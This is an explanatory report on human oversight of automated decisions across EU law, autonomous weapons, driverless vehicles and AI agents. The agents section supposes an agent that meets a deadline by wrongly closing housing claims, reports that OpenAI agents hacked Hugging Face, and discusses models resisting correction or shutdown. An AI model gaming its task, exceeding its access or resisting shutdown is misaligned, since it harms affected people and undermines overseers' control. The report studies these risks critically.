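Only four member states implemented the Directive on time, Stawiska reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). They are Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, going by Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) and the list of three that Simet and Bacciarelli published the day before the deadline. About half of the others were debating legislation at that point, while eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

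The delay affects workers directly because a directive binds states, not private companies. Until her country passes a law, Ana cannot hold a delivery platform to the two-week deadline in court or insist on a contact person. She would have to rely on Article 22 and prove, or make the platform disprove, that no human took a meaningful part in the decision. On the day of the deadline for passing these laws, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take governments to the CJEU, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for implementing a whistleblower directive late.

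### The Digital Omnibus and the future of Article 22

While national parliaments had yet to implement this law, the Commission proposed loosening the GDPR. In November 2025 it presented the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The package would replace the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions, at the opening of Article 22, with a rule that organisations may make such decisions only in the three situations that are now exceptions. It would also specify that a solely automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

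The change of form attracted most of the criticism. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the provision would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, likewise accuses the Commission of moving away from a general ban to make automated decisions easier. Taken literally, though, "only in these three situations" and "never, except in these three situations" permit the same decisions. The danger is that courts, which usually interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, might interpret a list of permitted cases more generously.

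The clause on necessity is a substantive change. On the regulators' strict reading, a bank with twenty loan officers who could process its applications by hand must ask whether it needs to leave the decision to a program at all. Under the Commission's proposal, having those loan officers would no longer count against the bank's case that automation is necessary.

Supporters of the amendment reasonably argue that a very strict test of necessity would leave the contract exception nearly empty, because a human could make almost any decision about a contract, if slowly. Companies would then have to rely on consent, which most customers give without reading the terms. Opponents can reply that under a strict test companies must justify removing people from decisions before they do it, and that a bank with twenty loan officers is the kind of company that should have to. Customers would keep the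 safeguards in either case, so a rejected borrower could still demand human intervention. The dispute is about whether a person should make the decision in the first place or only get involved on request.

The Omnibus package would hardly affect Ana's application to the city, since the city depends on a statute and not on a contract, or the rule that only a human may suspend a platform worker, which is in a different law. But it could make it harder for workers to find out what happened to them. The Commission also wants to let organisations refuse requests for access to personal data when people misuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. Uber drivers relied on access requests to fight for their rights as workers. Turki reports in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Omnibus would weaken employees'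 data protection rights.

Member states soon resisted the proposed changes to Article 22. In February, the presidency of the Council of the EU, where the national governments negotiate, circulated its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The following month, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise draft that appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. EDRi was assessing an early draft, not the position the governments finally agreed on 21 October, which the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

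The AI part of the package moved faster and reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The data protection part still has to go through the European Parliament, where members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). The Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text, and either could bring the Commission's wording back into the negotiations. Until a new law takes effect, the prohibition that the CJEU recognised in the SCHUFA case still applies.

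## The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight

Article 22 of the GDPR limits what an organisation may decide without a person, and the EU AI Act adds rules on how software companies build their products. Article 14 of the Act turns the first requirement of the 2019 expert guidelines into binding law: a company may not sell a high-risk AI system in the EU unless people can effectively oversee it. The rule was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed it only days before. It will apply to most systems that help to make decisions about individuals from 2 December 2027.

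### What makes a system high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. First, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that certain EU product safety laws regulate and that needs an independent check before sale. Software that looks for tumours on scans can fall into this group as a medical device. Second, a system can be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, essential services and policing. The list includes tools that sift job applications and programs that estimate whether someone qualifies for housing benefit.

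The program must also be an AI system, meaning it infers from its input how to produce a prediction, recommendation or decision. Article 14, like the Council of Europe's treaty, would therefore probably not cover a program that only added up payments labelled "wages". But the Act can still cover a program whose rules were written by people. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed Article 14, lists expert systems among the AI technologies that inspection bodies may assess.

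The classification depends on the purpose intended by the *provider*, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities. They cannot avoid the high-risk category just by forbidding a use in the terms of service, because the European Commission also looks at advertising and examples. If a company promotes its general-purpose chatbot by showing it ranking CVs, a clause forbidding that use does not exempt the system.

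Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system as high-risk, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a recruitment tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a human makes the final choice. An employer therefore cannot leave the AI Act's scope by involving a person, as it can with Article 22 of the GDPR. A provider can still conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasons and register the system.

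### Article 14 step by step

In the European Commission's consolidated text, the first paragraph of Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A provider therefore cannot use human oversight as an excuse for a careless product. Oversight must also cover misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

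The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In Ana's case, the software company might program a pause before any refusal goes out, or instruct the city to have an employee check the refusals each morning. The company must decide on these measures before it supplies the system.

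Article 14 then lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose Ana's city buys a program that estimates income with a statistical model, and a team leader in the benefits office oversees it. The team leader must be able to understand the program's abilities and limits and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong. To help her, the provider could tell her that the program's estimates are unreliable for people with irregular pay, and give her a chart of daily refusals. She must also be able to interpret the output correctly. She would treat an estimate of €2,500 differently if she knew it was the middle of a range from €1,500 to €3,500.

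The provider must also enable the person overseeing the program to remain aware of automation bias, particularly if the program makes recommendations that people act on. This is a modest requirement, because someone can know about a bias and still have it. A warning on the login screen might satisfy its wording, but not the general duty to make oversight effective.

In any particular situation, the team leader must be able to leave the system unused, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She could ignore the estimate and calculate Ana's income herself, change the refusal before it goes out, or undo it afterwards. She must also be able to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The European Parliament asked for "kill switches" in 2017. The Act adds the requirement of a safe state, which matters because stopping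 the program could do more damage than the fault if it also stopped the rent payments of everyone who already received them.

### When two people must confirm a match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. Suppose a stadium lawfully uses such a system and it identifies a visitor as a banned fan. The stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

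The word "separately" matters. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five. If they judge independently, both will wrongly confirm only one false match in 25. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at one in five, the same as with a single checker.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is large because it covers the authorities that can arrest or deport someone after a false match. It can be reasonable where officers must act within seconds, but Article 14 does not limit it to emergencies. The rest of Article 14 still applies when the second check is not required.

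The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate limits on police searches of recordings for a suspect's face. Officers need authorisation, either in advance or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. They do not need it for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data connected with it. They may never base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the AI system's output.

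### What the deployer owes, and to whom

Under Article 26, a deployer such as Ana's city must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The Polish job centres whose managers discouraged advisers from changing results would have trouble meeting this standard. The 2026 amendments left this requirement in place but weakened a more general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any specific level of it.

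The city must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the program as instructed endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend the program and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer that introduces a high-risk system at work must tell the affected workers and their representatives beforehand.

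Article 26 requires deployers of systems on the Annex III list to tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. This duty benefits Ana directly, and it also applies when an officer makes the final decision. It addresses the EDPS's concern that people do not always know a program was involved.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain AI-based decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system on the Act's list of high-risk systems, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that the right does not cover systems that serve as safety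 components in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply.

A critique from AlgoSoc argues that the right in Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a right to an explanation. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it adds little when a program decides alone. It is more useful when a human takes a real part in the decision. If an officer refused Ana after considering her file and the program's estimate, Article 22 of the GDPR would not apply, but she could still use Article 86 to find out how much the estimate counted.

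The Act gives people no general right to human review or human contact. Ana can learn that the program put her income at €2,500, but the Act does not entitle her to have a person reconsider that figure or to speak to a member of staff. The team leader must have the power to reverse the refusal, but Ana cannot make her use it. Ana can complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems if she thinks someone has broken the Act. Her complaint might lead the city to fix its program, but she would have to rely on the GDPR or her country's rules on appeals to get a new decision on her claim.

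When Article 86 begins is also not entirely clear. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), a consumer manual on the Austrian social ministry's website, gave the date as 2 August 2026. The postponement did not change that date, because it covers only parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the rule that makes the systems on the list high-risk is in Chapter III and starts in December 2027. A city could argue that until then no system meets the legal definition of high-risk, on which the right to an explanation depends.

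### Article 14 and Article 22 applied to a hiring tool

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a person be able to oversee the system effectively, whereas much under Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a person took part in the decision. Baum and Laux argue that well-organised oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than the human participation that Article 22 seems to require, because someone who must approve every decision may do so without thinking.

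An overseer with the power to intervene can catch errors that a reviewer who must approve every decision misses. Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications and its hiring tool recommends rejecting 800. Sixty of those applicants are rejected only because the tool marks down anyone with a career gap of more than a year, including parents who stayed at home with a child. If a recruiter must approve every rejection, the recruiter might spend ten seconds on each and confirm all 800 in a little over two hours. If the rejections instead go out automatically after two days unless someone intervenes, a trained overseer could use that time to compare the reasons for rejection, notice the career gaps, reverse the sixty decisions and switch the tool off until the provider has repaired it.

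The overseer does more for the applicants than the recruiter, even though the overseer takes part in far fewer decisions. But this depends on the kind of mistake. If the tool misreads one applicant's foreign diploma, the error will not show up in any pattern, and a recruiter who actually reads the file is more likely to catch it. At five minutes per file, reading all 800 would take about 67 hours. It also depends on the overseer being at work. If they are ill for those two days, all 800 rejections go out, whereas a process that needs a recruiter's approval would wait.

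Baum and Laux compare good oversight with the wording of Article 22, but courts and regulators have read more into that wording. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam court looked for real human influence, and a recruiter with ten seconds per file would probably fail that test. Their argument is therefore a better criticism of token approval than of Article 22 as authorities now apply it. It is also conceptual, and they do not measure whether overseers protect applicants better in practice.

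An employer cannot choose between the two articles, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR's protections in place. The rejections sent after two days without a person's decision are solely automated, so the employer needs one of Article 22's exceptions and must let rejected applicants ask for human intervention. The applicant with the foreign diploma would need that right, while the sixty applicants with career gaps would benefit more from the overseer.

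### Three problems with Article 14

The Act requires effective oversight but sets no measure of effectiveness. Baum and Laux regard this as a hard problem because nobody knows the true point at which a system is "safe enough", and because the overseer's performance depends on the technology, the person and the workplace together. For most systems on the Annex III list, the provider also makes the first assessment of its own product, so a company that sells a hiring tool decides whether recruiters can oversee it. According to the European Union's 2026 amendments, only biometric systems on that list may currently need an outside inspection body.

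A fixed number would be easier to check, but if the law required overseers to change 5% of results, some would change good decisions to reach the quota. A better reply to the criticism is that providers can test oversight before selling a system, for instance by planting known errors in the output and counting how many the overseers find. Article 14 does not expressly require such a test, and a provider that runs one still has to decide what score is good enough.

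Dividing oversight between provider and deployer can also leave responsibility unclear. *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, criticises the Act for being clear about its aims but less clear about the particular duties of organisations that use AI. A provider's instructions could require a qualified employee to check every result, even when the deployer is a small firm without the staff to do it. Article 26 also lets deployers organise their own resources for oversight, so each company could blame the other when the checks fail.

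Some division of duties between provider and deployer is unavoidable, because a software company cannot hire the city's staff or give them more time. Article 14 also limits what the provider can pass on, since the measures must be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". An instruction that no ordinary customer could follow would probably not qualify. Deployers can also take on the provider's duties if they put their own name on a high-risk system, modify it substantially or repurpose another AI system for a high-risk use. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to sift CVs might have to meet both sets of duties, even though it did not build the underlying technology.

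The third difficulty is speed. If a system balances an electricity grid within milliseconds, no one can review an instruction before it takes effect. Baum and Laux suggest *anticipatory* oversight for such cases, in which people set limits before the system runs, inspect what it did and revise the limits. This is sensible engineering, but it may not satisfy Article 14, which requires that people can oversee a system while it is in use. Baum and Laux's own definition requires an overseer to be in a position to monitor operations consciously and intervene.

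Most decisions about individuals, though, don't need to be made that fast. Ana's city sends its refusals at night for convenience, and it could hold them until an officer has looked at them in the morning. A provider that says its benefits program works too fast for human oversight should first have to explain why it needs to work that fast.

### Standards and guidelines

Providers are supposed to get more precise instructions from *harmonised standards*, technical documents that turn the law's requirements into specifications. Once a standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. In July, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced that they had published the first standard for the AI Act, which covers quality management, not human oversight (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026).

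The standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, records the draft's publication on 7 August 2026 and a public enquiry until 7 October. The table of contents that DIN published shows that the drafters have taken up several of the criticisms. The draft has sections on how quickly an overseer must react, cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible, conditions for measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, and keeping the reviewers of biometric matches independent of each other. It also has a section on testing for automation bias, which could require more than the awareness that Article 14 mentions.

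The standards bodies have tried to speed up this work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry has a positive outcome. The bodies would then address comments from the enquiry in the next version. If they use this measure for the oversight standard, a union or patient group that found a gap in the draft might see the standard published before the gap is fixed.

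The European Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. They explain which systems are high-risk but not how to oversee them. The Commission must issue separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14, and on deployers' duties under Article 26.

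### The delay of 2026

The European Union gave the late standards and guidance, together with the slow appointment of national authorities, as its reasons for postponing the rules. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. It sets these dates for Articles 14 and 26:

| Type of system | Date |
|---|---|
| New systems on the Annex III list, such as hiring tools | 2 December 2027 |
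| New systems under product safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Most other existing high-risk systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The regulation also moved machinery out of the Act's direct scope. The Commission must add matching requirements to the law on machines, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission can limit specific duties under the Act, including those in Article 14, where the product's own safety law offers at least equivalent protection.

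A delay is defensible when companies do not yet know what inspectors will expect, but its effect on existing systems is harder to defend. The exemption for these systems now covers everything that reaches the market before the new dates, so the postponement extended it by sixteen months for hiring tools. It also covers later copies of the same model. A provider that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to new employers without meeting Article 14, as long as the design does not change significantly. Most software changes often, so the length of the exemption will depend on which updates the authorities count as significant. Ana's city, however, must bring an existing benefits program into compliance by August 2030 even if the program does not change.

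## Driverless vehicles, weapons and AI agents

Some systems have to act before anyone can approve their actions, whereas Ana's city could hold its refusals until the morning. A driverless bus that waited for permission to brake for a pedestrian would hit them. People can still control such a system by setting limits in advance, stopping it, or undoing what it has done. The best-known theory of this kind of control grew out of the debate on weapons.

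### Meaningful human control

Once launched, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In 2012 the British campaign group Article 36 demanded a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) called for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under "meaningful human control". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that others were using the phrase without specifying whether people should control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. A commander who can switch a weapon off has some control over it, but may know nothing about the target it is about to hit.

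Shortly before the European Group on Ethics adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2018, the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Like Baum and Laux, they think that someone who pushes a button by reflex has very little control. They start from a theory that people are morally responsible for an action if they could have responded to good reasons against it and if the way they decided was their own. A man whose phobia keeps him from crossing the street to help a stranger fails the first condition, because he sees the reason to help but cannot act on it.

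They derive two conditions from this theory. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter for those reasons, so that it would behave differently if the reasons or the facts were different. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

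Suppose Ana's city runs a driverless shuttle bus that braked for every pedestrian in a year of tests. It has learned to react to the painted stripes of a crossing, because nearly all the pedestrians in its training pictures were standing on a crossing. The shuttle fails the tracking condition despite its perfect record, because people want it to brake for the person, and it would drive on if snow covered the stripes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar fault in a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

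Now suppose the engineers know about the stripes but assume the bus company will not run the shuttle in snow. The manager accepts responsibility for the service but believes the shuttle copes with snow. The tracing condition fails here too, because nobody both understands the system and feels answerable for its use, and nobody cancels the service on the first snowy morning. It may be enough for the engineers to warn the manager, who then keeps the shuttle in the depot when it snows. The city could also give the shuttle a lane without pedestrians, since under the theory people can change a system's surroundings instead of the system.

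Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, and other writers on weapons disagree about whether someone should. Some say an operator must make a "near-time decision" to start every attack. Others think a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures keeps control even if nobody takes part in the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control earlier and from a distance, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge, among other things, how accurate the weapon is, whether civilians may be nearby and whether staff could deactivate it immediately.

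They find a civilian parallel in aircraft collision avoidance systems. In a split-second emergency, pilots normally defer to the system, although they can override it. A pilot who neglected to check beforehand whether the system would let them do their job may be responsible for an accident because of that omission. If the pilot could not have found the fault, the designers may be responsible.

One difficulty with the theory is deciding which reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that they be human reasons, so they accept that a weapon can be under meaningful human control while a commander deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports an opposing view, that the system must respond to good reasons and not just to whatever motivates the person in charge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 version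 makes it clear whom to blame for the attack, but it also means that a system can be fully under control and still do terrible things to the people it affects. The two conditions are also very general. *Meaningful human control* (2021) calls them "high-level design requirements", and an engineer still has to decide how reliably a shuttle must brake before it counts as tracking human reasons.

Governments have not agreed on any binding rule for autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026 a conference in Geneva on the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states settled for a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference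 falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American as well as Russian opposition. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving, in force since 28 July 2021, sets detailed rules for driverless vehicles and allows them in defined operating areas. Earlier law required a driver, as the law firm Hogan Lovells points out. Luther, another law firm, describes driverless operation in defined areas as the fourth of five stages towards fully automated driving. A state authority must approve each area. The government's explanatory memorandum gives shuttle buses as an example, according to the Library of Congress (2021).

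The Act requires a *technical supervisor* instead of a driver, a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* describes the supervisor as someone who must monitor the vehicle. The monitoring need not be constant, because the vehicle must be able to drive without permanent supervision and alert the supervisor in good time when it needs a decision.

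Suppose Ana is on the shuttle when a delivery van blocks the lane, and the shuttle can only pass by crossing a solid white line. The shuttle may not break traffic law on its own, so it enters what the Act calls a *minimal risk state* by stopping in the safest place it can reach and switching on its hazard lights. It then proposes a route round the van and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. If the supervisor sees that the manoeuvre would not endanger anyone and approves it, the shuttle drives on.

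If nobody answers, the shuttle stays where it is. It must also stop by itself if it loses its connection to the supervisor or reaches the limits of what it can handle. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the Act requires the vehicle to enter the minimal risk state instead of carrying it out. This rule is hard to reconcile with the European Parliament's call for human control "at all times", but it is sensible, because a supervisor looking at a screen might miss a cyclist whom the shuttle's sensors have detected.

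When the vehicle enters the minimal risk state, the supervisor must also contact the passengers immediately. Ana therefore hears from a person without having to ask, which the EU AI Act does not offer her after a refusal of housing benefit.

The arrangement depends on the supervisor having time to respond. If one person looks after twenty shuttles and each needs three minutes of help an hour, the calls fill the whole hour. Several shuttles would then often be waiting at once, and on a snowy morning the queue would be much longer. Stopping is also less safe in some places, such as in a tunnel or outside a fire station.

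If a child runs into the road, the shuttle has to brake within a fraction of a second, too quickly for the supervisor to intervene. People control how it responds through rules they set beforehand. The Act requires an accident avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable. If the system cannot avoid endangering someone, it may not choose between people based on personal characteristics such as age or sex.

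This ban on choosing between people follows the work of a German government ethics commission, which published twenty rules for automated driving in June 2017. The commission wanted a clear distinction between driverless vehicles and those with a driver who can override the vehicle and remains responsible. It did not insist that a person must always be able to override the vehicle. If there is a driver, the vehicle's records should show whether the driver or the vehicle had control. The commission also wanted designers to make abrupt handovers to the driver practically unnecessary, and vehicles to reach a safe condition in an emergency without human help.

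Less automated cars show why abrupt handovers should be avoided. German law lets their drivers turn their attention away from the road as long as they can take back control when necessary. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 55 metres in two seconds, so a driver who is reading a newspaper and gets two seconds' warning has the formal power to override the car but little chance of using it well.

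### AI agents and shutdown

An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, for instance by reading files, writing messages and running other software. Suppose a city tells an agent to clear a backlog of 500 housing claims by Friday. If each claim takes forty steps, an officer who had to approve every step would face 20,000 requests.

Even an officer who managed this might not have the agent under control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* draws on a distinction between reasons close to an action and more distant ones. The officer's close reason is the intention to send this letter now. The more distant reason is that people who cannot pay their rent should get the help they are entitled to. An agent can respond perfectly to the close reason and ignore the distant one. For example, it might close every claim that lacks a document without asking the applicant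 for it. Each letter would look correct and the backlog would be gone by Friday, but Ana would have no money for the rent.

Some developers want to train their models to accept such limits. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models on 14 September 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the code would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to treat any violation as a failure. An agent that could not clear the backlog within the rules would have to leave the job unfinished. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the matter urgent after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July.

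Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that Microsoft's code is meant to guide models from 2027 onwards. Microsoft invited comments for six weeks and plans to use the text in training. The code is voluntary, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a means of stopping them. Training a model on a rule does not guarantee that the model will follow it. Microsoft evidently recognises this danger, since its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, among the risks the company assesses.

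Anthropic has made a comparable commitment in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models. In the January 2026 version, it asks Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut it down, though Claude may express disagreement. Reuters notes that Anthropic is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude can develop sentience or moral status, while Microsoft asserts that its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare. A developer can apparently ask its models to accept shutdown without first settling whether they could be sentient or have moral status.

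A model that accepts shutdown is useful only if someone notices the problem in time. If an officer halts a city's AI agent after it has wrongly closed 200 claims, the letters to the claimants have already gone out. The city then needs a record of what the agent did and enough staff to reopen the files.

### What people can approve, stop or reverse

A person can approve an individual decision beforehand if waiting does little harm, as with the shuttle's route round the van and Ana's refusal. When a system has to act at once, people can only approve the rule it will follow, such as braking for pedestrians or staying in the depot when it snows. That works as long as they have foreseen the circumstances, which is easier on a fixed bus route than across a whole country.

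Other activities, such as the agent working through the backlog or a shuttle with a failing sensor, involve too many steps for a person to approve each one, but last long enough for someone to interrupt them. Stopping them prevents further mistakes but does not undo earlier ones. Stopping also has to be safer than continuing, which it would not be for an aircraft already swerving to avoid a collision.

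If the system finishes before anyone notices, people can only reverse the result. The city can reopen a closed claim and pay what it owes, and a platform can restore a courier's account. Reversing a decision gets harder with time. For example, if Ana has already lost her flat, back payments will not return it.

Nobody can reverse a fatal collision or a missile strike. If there is also no time to stop the system, human control depends entirely on what people approved in advance. They should not hand over the decision if they cannot foresee the system's operating conditions well enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reached this conclusion about the robotic weapons of 2018, arguing that no one would have meaningful control over such weapons if they could start attacks without supervision in an unpredictable environment.

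## National laws and charters on automated decisions

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a public authority may leave a serious decision to a program if a national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. Whether Ana's city may refuse her at night without an officer therefore depends largely on where she lives. *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) compares eleven legal systems and finds that most have no general law expressly authorising public authorities to automate decisions. Among the countries that have legislated, France restricts the kind of program, Germany restricts the kind of decision, and the United Kingdom mainly regulates what happens after a decision is made.

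### France: people must set the rules

In 2018 the French government wanted to relax the 1978 ban on fully automated decisions in public services. In its impact study, it argued that calculating income tax does not require a human, and that authorities could serve the public better by making large numbers of routine decisions quickly. The study is quoted in *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), a report by the Defender of Rights, the French ombudsman.

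Parliament kept the prohibition in principle but created a wide exception for administrative decisions. An authority may now make a decision by algorithm alone if it tells the person it is doing so and explains how the algorithm works. It must also keep control of the system, provide human intervention on appeal and use no sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Courts still may not automate decisions that involve assessing a person's behaviour.

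Opponents took the law to the Constitutional Council, which can strike down statutes before they take effect. They argued that authorities would stop judging individual cases and that nobody would know which rules a self-learning program had applied. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Council upheld the exception because it only lets an algorithm apply rules and criteria that people have defined in advance. But the Council added that the authority must understand the program and any changes to it well enough to explain in detail how it treated the person concerned. An algorithm that can revise its own rules therefore cannot be the sole basis of a decision "without oversight and validation by the data controller", meaning the organisation responsible for it.

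The rule on self-revision is binding, but narrower than a ban on machine learning. If the program in Ana's city learned from past claims and changed how it treats irregular wages every night, the city could not rely on it alone. If the program instead stayed fixed until staff had tested and approved a new version, the rule would not prevent the city from doing so. The city would still have to explain to Ana how the program reached €2,500, and for a complex model that may be the harder condition to meet.

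The Council's decision also bars an authority from letting an algorithm decide alone if the authority cannot disclose how the algorithm works without breaching a legally protected secret. When someone appeals, the authority may not rely exclusively on the algorithm again, so a person should review the case.

The Defender of Rights doubts that these safeguards work as well in practice as they appear to. It receives few complaints about algorithms, because people complain about the result and cannot see how an authority reached it. It also questions how much the human contributes when an authority calls a decision "partially automated". Family allowance funds, for example, assign claimants risk scores that influence whom the funds inspect. The score is not formally a decision, although it may lead to an inspection.

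Requiring people to write the rules also gives those people considerable power. Sciences Po Bordeaux, a university, ranks applicants with its own algorithm instead of the ministry's standard tool. This algorithm compares a pupil's marks with the class average, and favours pupils with grants and pupils from schools in a programme that widens access to higher education. In 2023, pupils with grants made up 12% of the applicants it classed as eligible, compared with 5% under the ministry's tool. Pupils from the access programme made up 19%, compared with 3%. People controlled both algorithms, and for many applicants the choice between them mattered more than a review of an individual file would have.

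The French exception gives people a reviewer but no right to talk to anyone. The Defender of Rights estimates that digital services exclude some 10 million people. It recommends that authorities keep counters, letters and the telephone alongside online procedures, but the recommendation is not binding.

### Germany: a law for each use, and no discretion

Germany added section 35a to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2017. According to the text reproduced in lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and "weder ein Ermessen noch ein Beurteilungsspielraum besteht" (there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment). An authority therefore cannot fully automate a decision on its own initiative, because a provision other than section 35a must authorise it. The section also serves as guidance for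 lawmakers on what kind of decision they should allow to be fully automated.

In Germany, a regional broadcaster may issue public broadcasting licence fee notices automatically, but only where it has no discretion (treaty provision *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, Gesetze Bayern). Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, name only these notices and vehicle registration as practical examples of full automation under general administrative law.

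The test of discretion is not exact. Some laws oblige an authority to grant a permit unless a "prevailing public interest" stands against it. The authority legally has no discretion in these cases, because a court can fully review how it interprets the phrase, but a program can hardly apply the phrase. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that scholars would like section 35a to exclude such cases, but that its legislative history does not support them. Conversely, an authority may formally have discretion but only one lawful choice in practice, and automation may then be permissible.

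Lawmakers can also meet the test by changing the rules for a benefit. If a statute lets an officer make allowance for hardship, parliament can remove that power, which makes the decision suitable for automation. A human who reviews the decision on appeal then has no more discretion than the program.

Section 35a would probably not apply to Ana's case, because German social benefits have their own procedural code. That code allows full automation unless the individual case gives a reason for an official to handle it, which is a looser test than requiring that the decision involve no discretion. But the authority must also consider relevant facts that the applicant supplies and the automatic procedure would not discover. If Ana had written on her form that March included €900 in arrears, the city would have had to take that into account.

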